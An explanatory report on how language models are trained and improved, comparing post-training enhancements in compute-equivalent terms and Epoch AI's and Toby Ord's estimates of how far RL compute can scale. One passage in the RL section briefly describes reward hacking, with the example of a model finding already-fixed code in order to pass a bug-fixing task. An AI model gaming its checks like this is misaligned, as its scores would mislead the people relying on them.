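# Epoch AI and Toby Ord on post-training enhancements and scaling RL compute

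## How language models are trained, run and improved

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of building one, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Companies then make it more useful by training it further, on examples or by trial and error, and by giving it better instructions, access to tools and more time for each question. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks trends in AI, and Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, have both published estimates of how much computation, or compute, these later improvements are worth and how long they can continue.

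### From text to a trained model

Tokens are pieces of text, such as whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Every model has a fixed list of them. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord puts the list at about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 and about 100,000 for GPT-4. Some newer models have about 250,000.

How a model processes tokens depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During pre-training, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this trillions of times. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents the process in unusual detail for six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest was first trained on 15.1 trillion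 tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages, which took most of the compute. It was then trained with the same objective on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material.

Fine-tuning is additional training after pre-training, typically on much less data, to bring out particular skills. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the tokens of demonstrations, such as worked solutions or good conversations. The K2-Horizon team used about 330 billion tokens to train its largest model this way, roughly 2% of the number used in pre-training.

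Training on demonstrations requires a person or model that can already produce them, while reinforcement learning (RL) requires only a way to score the result. The model attempts a task, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever led to high scores. Companies first used RL on language models mainly to make chatbots helpful and polite, using scores that approximated human preferences. The RL covered in this report relies mostly on automatic checks and has mainly produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

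### One episode of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the procedure in enough detail to follow. The description below is of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version that went from pre-training to RL without first training on demonstrations.

An episode starts with a task, such as a competition mathematics problem whose answer is a single number. The model writes its reasoning and then a final answer in a fixed format. It chooses each token with some randomness, so its attempts at the same problem differ. DeepSeek had the model make 16 attempts at each problem and limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words. It doubled that limit late in training.

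Nobody reads the reasoning. A simple program picks out the final answer and compares it with the correct one; for a coding problem, it runs the model's code on a set of prepared tests. As Science News summarised the scheme, a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. (DeepSeek added a second reward for keeping to the format, which the example below leaves out.)

The training program next compares the 16 attempts with one another. It gives each a score, the advantage:

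advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. In the final step, the update, the program changes the weights so that the tokens of the correct attempts become more probable in similar situations and those of the incorrect attempts less probable. To prevent abrupt changes, the program limits how much credit it gives for any one shift in probability and penalizes the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself.

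DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, each with 32 problems, 512 attempts and up to 17 million tokens of generated text. Most of those tokens individually provide little information about what went right. The model gets feedback once per attempt, after thousands of tokens, whereas in pre-training it gets a correction at every token.

The model learns nothing from a task if its 16 attempts all succeed or all fail, because every advantage is then zero and the task doesn't change the weights. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI companies and at the start-ups that supply them with training tasks, heard repeatedly that a task should be hard but possible, with at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. They also describe tasks that now extend well beyond mathematics. In one, the model must search an imitation of the Airbnb website for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city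 for given dates, and a grader verifies its answer.

The check has to be quick, because the program runs it so often. Epoch AI pointed out in a primer on reasoning models that a robot arm that takes several minutes to load a dishwasher yields very few rewards per day. The check also has to be hard to game. Models find ways to score well without doing the task, which developers call reward hacking. In a bug-fixing task, a model might look up later versions of the code, where the bug is already fixed.

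DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length, because the model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternatives. RL had therefore both improved the model's reasoning and made it write more each time somebody used it. Much of the later disagreement is about how much of the gain in accuracy came from each change.

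### Running the model, and building around it

After training, a model's weights usually stay fixed, but each use of the model still takes computation. This inference compute grows with the number of tokens the model writes. Ord explained it on the 80,000 Hours podcast by comparing the model to an employee. Pre-training is like sending that person through school and university. More inference compute is like giving them 100 minutes instead of 10 for a client's report, so they have time to draft, criticise and rearrange it before anyone else sees it.

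Scaffolding is a program around the model that structures its steps, memory, tools and calls to copies of itself. Suppose a user asks for a plan for a week's holiday for four people on a fixed budget. Without scaffolding, the model writes the plan in one response. With scaffolding, an ordinary program first prompts the model to list what needs to be settled. It then has one copy look up trains and another look up hotels, saves the prices in a file, and has a further copy add up the total with a calculator. If the total is over budget, the program sends the plan back for another round. The model's weights don't change. The plan may well be better, but it takes a dozen calls to the model instead of one, so this kind of scaffolding also uses more inference compute.

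A company pays for training once, but pays for inference every time the model is used. Suppose that a model's answers cost one cent each, and that the company could improve them either with a further round of training, for $1 million, or by letting the model write ten times as much, at ten cents an answer. The longer writing would add $90 to the cost of 1,000 answers, far less than the training, but $90 million to the cost of a billion. The two options cost the same at about 11 million answers.

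### FLOP, orders of magnitude and logarithmic charts

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb, which Epoch AI uses in its estimates, is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. The largest K2-Horizon model uses about 23 billion of its parameters for any one token, so its 15.1 trillion tokens of pre-training come to 6 × 23 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10²⁷ FLOP with a standard laptop running for 30 million years. At that rate, the K2-Horizon run would take the laptop about 60,000 years.

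People compare numbers of this size in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100, and four are a factor of 10,000. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3, since 3.16 times 3.16 is about 10.

Charts of AI performance often have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord explains how easily people misread these charts. A straight rising line means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute again, so the compute required grows exponentially even though the line looks like steady progress. The line cannot stay straight for ever, because a test score cannot pass 100%. The full curve is S-shaped, and the straight part typically covers the climb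 from about 20% to about 80%.

The slope of the line matters a great deal. If each tenfold increase in compute raises a test score by 10 percentage points with method A and by 5 points with method B, then B's line is half as steep.

| Gain in score | Compute needed with method A | Compute needed with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 3 times as much | 10 times |
| 10 points | 10 times | 100 times |
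| 20 points | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 30 points | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

If a line rises *s* points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of *g* points takes 10^(*g*/*s*) times as much compute. Method B's slope is half of A's, so its exponent is twice as large, and the factor it needs for any gain is the square of A's. Cutting a method's compute needs to a third shifts the whole line to the left but leaves the slope unchanged, so each further gain still takes the same factor.

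A method whose cost grows by a large factor can still be excellent value while spending on it is small, because the total also depends on where the spending starts. Suppose the two methods begin at the same score, with $1 million already going into A and only $100 into B. Gaining 20 points then brings spending to $100 million with A but only $1 million with B, even though B scales worse. For a 40-point gain, both cost $10 billion, and beyond that B is more expensive.

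### The works and the question they bear on

The works below address whether techniques applied around a model can achieve what further RL does. Some measure the techniques and others measure RL. If the techniques can match further RL, a group with only access to someone else's model could use scaffolding to get the gains its developer would get from another expensive round of training. Otherwise, progress depends more on the few companies able to pay for that training.

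The earliest paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, dates from December 2023. Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wrote it with Jean-Stanislas Denain of the University of California, Berkeley, Pablo Villalobos of Epoch, and Guillem Bas of the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. Epoch published it as a collaboration, and people often treat it as an Epoch report, but only Villalobos listed Epoch as an affiliation; Denain joined Epoch later. The paper covers post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after pre-training, such as tools, prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning on better data. Davidson and colleagues expressed the benefit of each as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

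The 2023 report was written before reasoning models existed. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. Epoch covered the new training method in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's. In May 2025, Josh You examined how much compute companies were spending on the RL stage and how much further they could increase it. In August, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the value of reasoning training. Like the 2023 report, they expressed the gain in terms of pre-training, estimating how much more of it GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, published on 26 September 2025, discussed OpenAI's decision to focus on the later stages of training a smaller model.

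Ord's essays appeared that same autumn. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published in September, is about how little information a model receives from each RL attempt; the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative republished it on 9 October. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, published on 3 October, Ord reworked the data behind Ho and Berg's estimate to separate the effects of RL itself and of longer answers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published on 20 October, he argued that RL scales poorly. Epoch replied to him in its newsletter in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*

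## How much later techniques add, measured in training compute

Davidson and colleagues converted every gain into training compute so they could compare how much each technique adds. Test scores alone don't allow this comparison, because a gain of five percentage points on one test may be a bigger achievement than a gain of ten on another.

### From a test score to a multiple of compute

They defined the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) in four steps:

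1. Measure the performance, p, of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute, C′, that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide one by the other: CEG = C′/C.

The training should be compute-optimal, meaning that the developer balances the size of the model against the amount of text to get the best performance from the compute. A CEG of 5 means that the technique improves performance on a particular test as much as five times the training compute would. The gain may be much smaller on other tests, because more pre-training tends to improve a model at nearly everything, while a tool such as a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

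Step 3 is the hard one because there is rarely a plain model of exactly the right strength to compare with. Davidson and colleagues trained no models themselves but searched published papers for cases in which a smaller model with the technique beat a larger model without it. If the larger model took 20 times as much compute and still did worse, a plain model would need more than 20 times the compute to match the smaller one, so the CEG is above 20. They usually couldn't tell from the data how far above. Where the smaller model fell just short, they used the compute ratio as a rough estimate of the CEG, and where a paper covered at least three sizes of plain model, they could fit a curve and read C′ from it.

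One of their examples is an OpenAI paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. OpenAI fine-tuned two GPT-3 models, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, on 7,500 of the problems. They had a fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each of those problems, marked each solution by its final answer, and trained a separate model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. On a new problem, the system writes 100 solutions and submits the one the verifier rates highest. The smaller model with a verifier solved more test problems than the larger model without one.

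OpenAI had pre-trained both sizes on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute differs in proportion to their parameters. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio, and therefore the minimum CEG, at 26. (Dividing 175 by 6 gives 29. Their figure fits 6.7 billion parameters, the size they use for a GPT-3 model elsewhere.) Cobbe and colleagues trained the verifier on 750,000 solutions of about 200 tokens each, or 150 million tokens, which is 0.05% of the pre-training total. But the system has to write and grade 100 solutions for every answer it gives, so inference takes 200 times as much compute. They found that scores rose until the system wrote about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier rates as correct.

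### What the techniques were worth in 2023

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five categories. Most of those they could measure had a CEG above 5, and most took less than 1% of the original training compute to add.

| Category | Example | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
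| Prompting | Chain of thought, in which the prompt leads the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on several tests | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | Above 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that picks one of 100 answers | Above 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on two tests, above 67 on two harder ones | 10% | 1 |

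The gain from a single technique could vary widely between tasks. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. On question answering, the evidence showed only that the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was above 7. Toolformer showed no significant gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

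Chain-of-thought prompting needs no training. The prompt includes a few problems with the reasoning written out, and the model imitates the style. On GSM8K, this improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did, which gives a CEG of about 9. It uses more compute at inference, since the reasoning can be ten times as long as the answer.

LATS is an example of a scaffold applied to a task that a bare model can also attempt. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) describes how it handles HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The model first writes a few tests, then five candidate programs. The scaffold runs each program on those tests and records the share it passes. It then selects a promising candidate, with some allowance for options it has explored less, shows the model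 what went wrong, and asks for five more. After eight rounds it submits the program with the highest value, which is then run on the benchmark's real tests for the first time.

With this scaffold, GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% of the problems, compared with 46.9% with chain of thought and 80.1% for GPT-4 on its own. OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues relied on common estimates that GPT-4 took about ten times as much as GPT-3.5, which gave a CEG above 10. They estimated that the scaffold multiplied inference compute by 80, based on eight rounds of five programs with two model calls per program. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos recalculated this factor as about 168, which the developers of LATS confirmed.

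A second estimate for LATS is far less reliable. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 for roughly ten times the compute. LATS raised GPT-3.5's score by 39 points over a simpler scaffold. Extending the line through the two plain models gives 10^(39/15), or a CEG of about 400. Davidson and colleagues called this very uncertain because the line was based on only two models. The experiment also made the task easier for LATS by allowing up to 50 attempts and revealing after each one whether the answer was right, which someone with a real question couldn't do.

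Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for most scaffolds. The formula requires a larger model that does the task without the scaffold, and often no such model could exist. One scaffold, Voyager, plays Minecraft by writing code for each skill, saving it, and reusing it in harder tasks. Another connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it plan and carry out chemical syntheses. A bare language model only returns text, so no amount of pre-training would let it mine ore or handle liquids, and C′ is undefined. In other cases the data were missing. Parsel, which splits a programming problem into small functions and searches for a combination that works, solved 25.5% of a set of problems where earlier models had solved at most 14.5%. Davidson and colleagues could not convert that difference into compute, and suggested comparing scaffolds with one another instead. Their evidence on how much compute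 scaffolding is worth comes from a single agent on two benchmarks.

### How far to trust the estimates

Davidson and colleagues' figures are pushed up in two ways. They usually took their data from one paper per technique, and the inventors of a technique tend to test it where it does well. Where a benchmark offered several valid comparisons, Davidson and colleagues also generally kept the one with the highest CEG.

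A high CEG can also mean that pre-training does little for the skill. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that fine-tuning alone would need a model of 10¹⁶ parameters, more than 50,000 times the size of GPT-3, to solve 80% of GSM8K. Almost any technique that works would have a large CEG against that baseline. The most extreme estimate, 1.2 million, comes from a curve fitted for a maths benchmark on which Google combined cleaned data with majority voting, where the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these fitted values implausibly high and reported only a lower bound of 2,000 in their summary.

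Chain of thought lost most of its apparent value when Davidson and colleagues checked it on other models. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so it was weaker than expected for its training compute, and a smaller model could match it more easily. In Appendix B, they repeated the estimate with Anthropic models, whose size and training text were probably better balanced. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, a maths test, the larger model did worse than the smaller one and the formula gave a meaningless answer, although chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. The tests in the appendix were also less mathematical than the originals, which explains some of the drop. Lifland and colleagues settled on a CEG of about 3 for an average task.

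The figures also can't simply be multiplied together. Davidson and colleagues suspected that a technique adds less when a model already has another, but found too few studies that measured techniques both separately and together. Lifland and colleagues filled the gap with guesses. They gave prompting with solved examples a CEG of 26 and chain of thought a CEG of 3, and put the pair at 45 rather than the product, 78. From such guesses they estimated that the combined CEG of all known techniques had been growing by about an order of magnitude a year. Other defensible guesses gave anything from 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude, and they asked readers not to take the number too seriously. They came to think that CEG had "serious flaws" and recommended using raw performance for longer-range forecasts.

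In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later measured the CEG of changes to pre-training by training models of up to 29 million parameters with and without a series of improvements. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a CEG of 21.7, but the improvements together gave 7.9. They also found that a CEG can depend heavily on scale. The CEG of using a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, instead of an older design called the LSTM grew from about 8 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a more demanding one. If post-training techniques behave similarly, a CEG measured on a small model in 2021 is weak evidence of the CEG for a large one.

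Davidson and colleagues listed many of these problems themselves and had little confidence in any single number. They argued that the estimates are still informative in aggregate, because together they indicate that techniques needing little compute can match one or two orders of magnitude of extra pre-training. Combining a dozen estimates does partly cancel out random error, but it does less to correct for favourable benchmarks and undertrained comparison models, which mostly inflate the estimates. Using lower bounds understates the gains by an unknown amount. It seems safe to conclude that several-fold gains were common on tests that suited the technique, but less safe to conclude more than that from the larger figures.

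Their main advice to developers was to leave a safety buffer. Others may find ways to improve a model after its release, so developers should apply safeguards, such as restricting access, at a lower level of capability than the one they consider dangerous.

These numbers are out of date, because they describe models such as GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4, and developers have since built some of the techniques into their models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that when a model is already optimized for reasoning, asking it to think step by step brings only marginal gains, and showing it worked examples from the dataset makes its performance significantly worse.

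Scaffolds have kept more of their value. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five recent models in three scaffolds on a benchmark for AI assistants, and the choice of scaffold alone changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by up to 28 percentage points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but on the harder questions the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), where capable models built scaffolds for weaker ones, the benefit shrank as the weaker model improved and had fewer errors left to correct. The two results are compatible if a scaffold's benefit depends on how much room a model has to improve on a given task. According to *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a scaffold limits which solutions a model can try, while the model determines how well they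 turn out, which is a reason to doubt that any scaffold has one fixed value.

### Reasoning models on the same scale

For their estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, this was about 9 times GPT-4o's compute. They repeated the calculation for other OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, and for two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with about 10 times in the middle. The reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on.

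The gains were also broader than those from many earlier techniques. Only about 10% of the benchmarks on which Epoch could compare reasoning models with their predecessors showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning seemed to help little with guessing where a photograph was taken or with writing fiction.

To separate the effect of RL from that of longer answers, Ho and Berg used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking". They took the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off as the effect of RL, and the further improvement with thinking on as the effect of longer reasoning. The two effects were roughly equal. Because CEGs multiply, half of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.

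They called all these estimates highly uncertain. OpenAI had also improved its pre-training methods from one GPT model to the next, which makes extra compute look more productive than it was and the CEG of reasoning look smaller. More importantly for the even split, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the improvement they credited to RL may have come from longer answers.

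Ord corrected for that difference in his reanalysis. He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's score against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis, and the results with different amounts of thinking lay close to a straight line. 3.5 Sonnet's score fell below this line. The vertical gap between that score and the line is the gain from RL at equal answer length, and the rise along the line from there is the gain from longer reasoning.

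| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, chains of reasoning were up to 30 times as long as before, and users pay for the extra length each time they use the model.

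Both analyses assume that Anthropic made 3.7 Sonnet by adding reasoning training to the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic described 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5 Sonnet, which makes this plausible but doesn't confirm it. If Anthropic also improved the underlying model in other ways, some of the 6, 9 and 4 points came from those improvements, and RL contributed even less at equal length. The straight line is a bigger problem for Ord, because it can't be right near the ends of the scale. He acknowledged that it accounts for some of the lopsided result on Mock AIME, but found that any S-shaped curve still left RL with by far the smaller share.

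Ord's percentages are not directly comparable with Ho and Berg's even split, because he divided up percentage points and they divided up multiples of compute. On an S-shaped curve, a percentage point corresponds to more compute in some places than in others. His figures also don't mean that a user could have had most of the gain by making 3.5 Sonnet write for longer, since on his account RL taught the model to use such long reasoning productively. His split therefore concerns whether the cost falls in training or in use, not what would have happened without RL. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes this use of the term "inference scaling", arguing that a gain comes from inference scaling only if the model's cost rises relative to what a human would cost for the same task.

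The comparison covers a single pair of models from one company, at an early stage of RL. Ord considered it more important to learn whether, from one generation of reasoning models to the next, ten times as much RL raises the whole line, makes it steeper, or mainly lets the model continue further along it. This is hard to determine from public data, because successive models also differ in other ways that would inflate the apparent effect of RL.

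## How far RL compute can grow, and what the growth costs

The RL stage of the first reasoning models took so little compute that companies could multiply it several times without spending much more on training overall. In a post for Epoch AI in May 2025, Josh You concluded that this would probably stop being possible within about a year.

### The forecast of May 2025

The forecast starts from the current growth rate of RL compute. When OpenAI launched o3, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute. The final version of o3 had ten times the compute of o1, but OpenAI did not say what kind of training compute the chart measured. Josh You inferred that it was RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with so little total training could hardly have scored that well. Since o3 came out four months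 after o1, he estimated that RL compute was growing tenfold every few months.

He then needed the size of the RL stage. OpenAI had not published it, so he looked at models whose developers had disclosed more.

| Model | RL compute | As a share of the base model's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | About 10²³ FLOP | Below 1% |
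| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Below 10²⁰ FLOP | Below 0.01% |

He calculated the Nvidia figure from 140,000 hours on H100 chips, assuming they ran at 30% of their maximum speed. For Microsoft's model, he multiplied 90 training steps by 64 problems, 8 attempts and a guess of 10,000 tokens per attempt. Both models are poor guides to o1 and o3 because their developers first trained them on reasoning written by other companies' reasoning models, and a company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy.

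The DeepSeek estimate, by Ege Erdil, assumes about 2 trillion generated tokens, and it is probably too high. DeepSeek's 10,400 training steps for R1-Zero, with 512 attempts each, come to at most 350 billion tokens, even if every attempt had run to the doubled length limit. At the same compute per token, that is about 10²³ FLOP. (R1 itself had its own RL stages, so the comparison is rough.)

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company's spending on RL was still small, that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to reach hundreds of millions. Josh You equated hundreds of millions of dollars with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest training runs at the time. xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's database to pass 10²⁶ FLOP.

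Tenfold growth every four months is 1,000-fold a year. The largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year, so RL was catching up by a factor of 250 a year. If RL started at 6 × 10²³ FLOP and total training compute at 10²⁶, RL would catch up in about 11 months. It would take 15 months starting from 10²³ FLOP and 5 months from 10²⁵. The forecast therefore doesn't depend much on RL's starting compute, which is the hardest number to estimate. It depends far more on the growth rate, which comes from a single pair of models. If RL compute had been growing tenfold a year, catching up from 6 × 10²³ FLOP would have taken more than five years.

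Once RL takes up a large part of a training run's compute, RL compute can't grow much faster than the run's total. Josh You expected progress in reasoning models to slow at that point, though he listed several ways he could be wrong. Companies might run out of suitably hard and varied problems first. They might also need so many experiments to find which tasks and rewards work that the final run is a small part of the total cost. But much of the progress so far might have come from better data and algorithms, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slowed.

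### GPT-5, GPT-6 and what companies disclose

OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, whereas earlier GPT generations had each taken about 100 times as much as the last. This fits a period in which RL was cheaper to scale than pre-training. Epoch AI explained the change in September 2025 with a rough illustration. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training, say $200 million and $2 million. If reasoning training improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training, as Ho and Berg had estimated, then a developer could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training.

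Epoch's explanation for why OpenAI didn't apply the new training to GPT-4.5 and get both benefits was that it lacked time. Experiments on a larger model take longer and use more compute, good training tasks take months to collect, and Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Josh You told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as a disaster. The saving applied only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

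Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. RL compute was growing tenfold every four months, and tripling it would soon nearly triple total training compute, so GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The forecast could be wrong if good pre-training data or RL tasks ran short.

GPT-6 Astra appears to have used more training compute than GPT-4.5, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Epoch had guessed that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which it put at around $500 million. At the prices Josh You used, $500 million buys about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s, running at 30% of their maximum speed, would perform that many operations in about three months, and Blackwell chips are considerably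 faster than H100s. The number of chips alone doesn't determine the total compute, though, and OpenAI has not disclosed how long the run lasted or how it divided the compute between pre-training and RL.

There is better evidence that RL compute caught up with pre-training compute at xAI, sooner than the May forecast suggested. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reproduced a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 on which the two appear about equal. In November 2025 he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to this point but not quite there. These companies do not publish RL's share of training compute for their leading models, so outsiders can't date the crossover at any of them.

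Compute budgets, which are more visible, are growing too slowly for RL compute to keep growing 1,000-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Spending somewhat understates growth in compute, because chips improve, and it includes the compute that serves customers, but adjusting for these would not bring growth close to the earlier rate.

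### The price of another factor of ten

Ord calculated how the crossover affects total training compute. If pre-training takes 1 unit of compute and RL takes 0.01, the total is 1.01 units, and ten times as much RL raises it to 1.1. If RL already takes 1 unit, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11. In general, if RL takes *r* units, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by (1 + 10*r*)/(1 + *r*).

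| RL compute before | Total before | Total after tenfold more RL | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimated that companies had increased RL compute about a millionfold by November 2025, which had at most doubled total training compute. A second millionfold increase would multiply the total by roughly half a million. He compared this with replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs that trained Grok 4 with five data centres, each as large as the original, then using five years of the world's electricity production to train the model. He expected companies to manage another one or two tenfold increases beyond GPT-5 before cheap growth ended.

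This arithmetic covers only the final training run, which is a small part of what companies spend on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The three companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

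The overhead that Josh You worried about is therefore large, but the data don't separate RL from pre-training, so they can't show whether RL needs more of it. The estimates are also imprecise. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, and the plausible cost of one of those models ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu also measured spending rather than FLOP. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

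A large overhead of experiments means that the next increase in RL raises a company's total research compute by a smaller proportion, provided that the overhead doesn't grow too. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute, including 10 for a final run split equally between pre-training and RL. Ten times as much RL raises the run to 55 units and the whole budget to 145, an increase of 45%. A second tenfold increase takes the budget to 595 units, which a company growing three- or fourfold a year would reach in about a year and a half. A third takes it to about 5,100, or roughly three years' growth from the start. These figures agree fairly well with Ord's estimate of one or two more jumps. But if experiments have to grow in proportion to the final run, the first increase alone multiplies the budget by 5.5.

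### The cost of every use

In Ord's account, the cost of training is less of a worry than the cost of running models, because frontier companies already spend more on running them. The first round of RL added only about 1% to training costs, while reasoning 30 times as long would multiply the cost of running the models by 30, and more users would raise it further.

Epoch AI accepted much of this in its February 2026 reply. RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting a model work productively for longer, and many of those tasks need more steps anyway. But Epoch AI disputed that the burden lasts, because the price of reaching any fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. The price falls because chips improve and because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, find ways to run the same model with less computation, and teach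 models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Its main example was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. Each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year, which is the bottom of Epoch's range. The reply also included a hypothetical task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it. Two years later, the task would cost $500 if the cost fell tenfold a year, or $2,000 if it fell fivefold a year.

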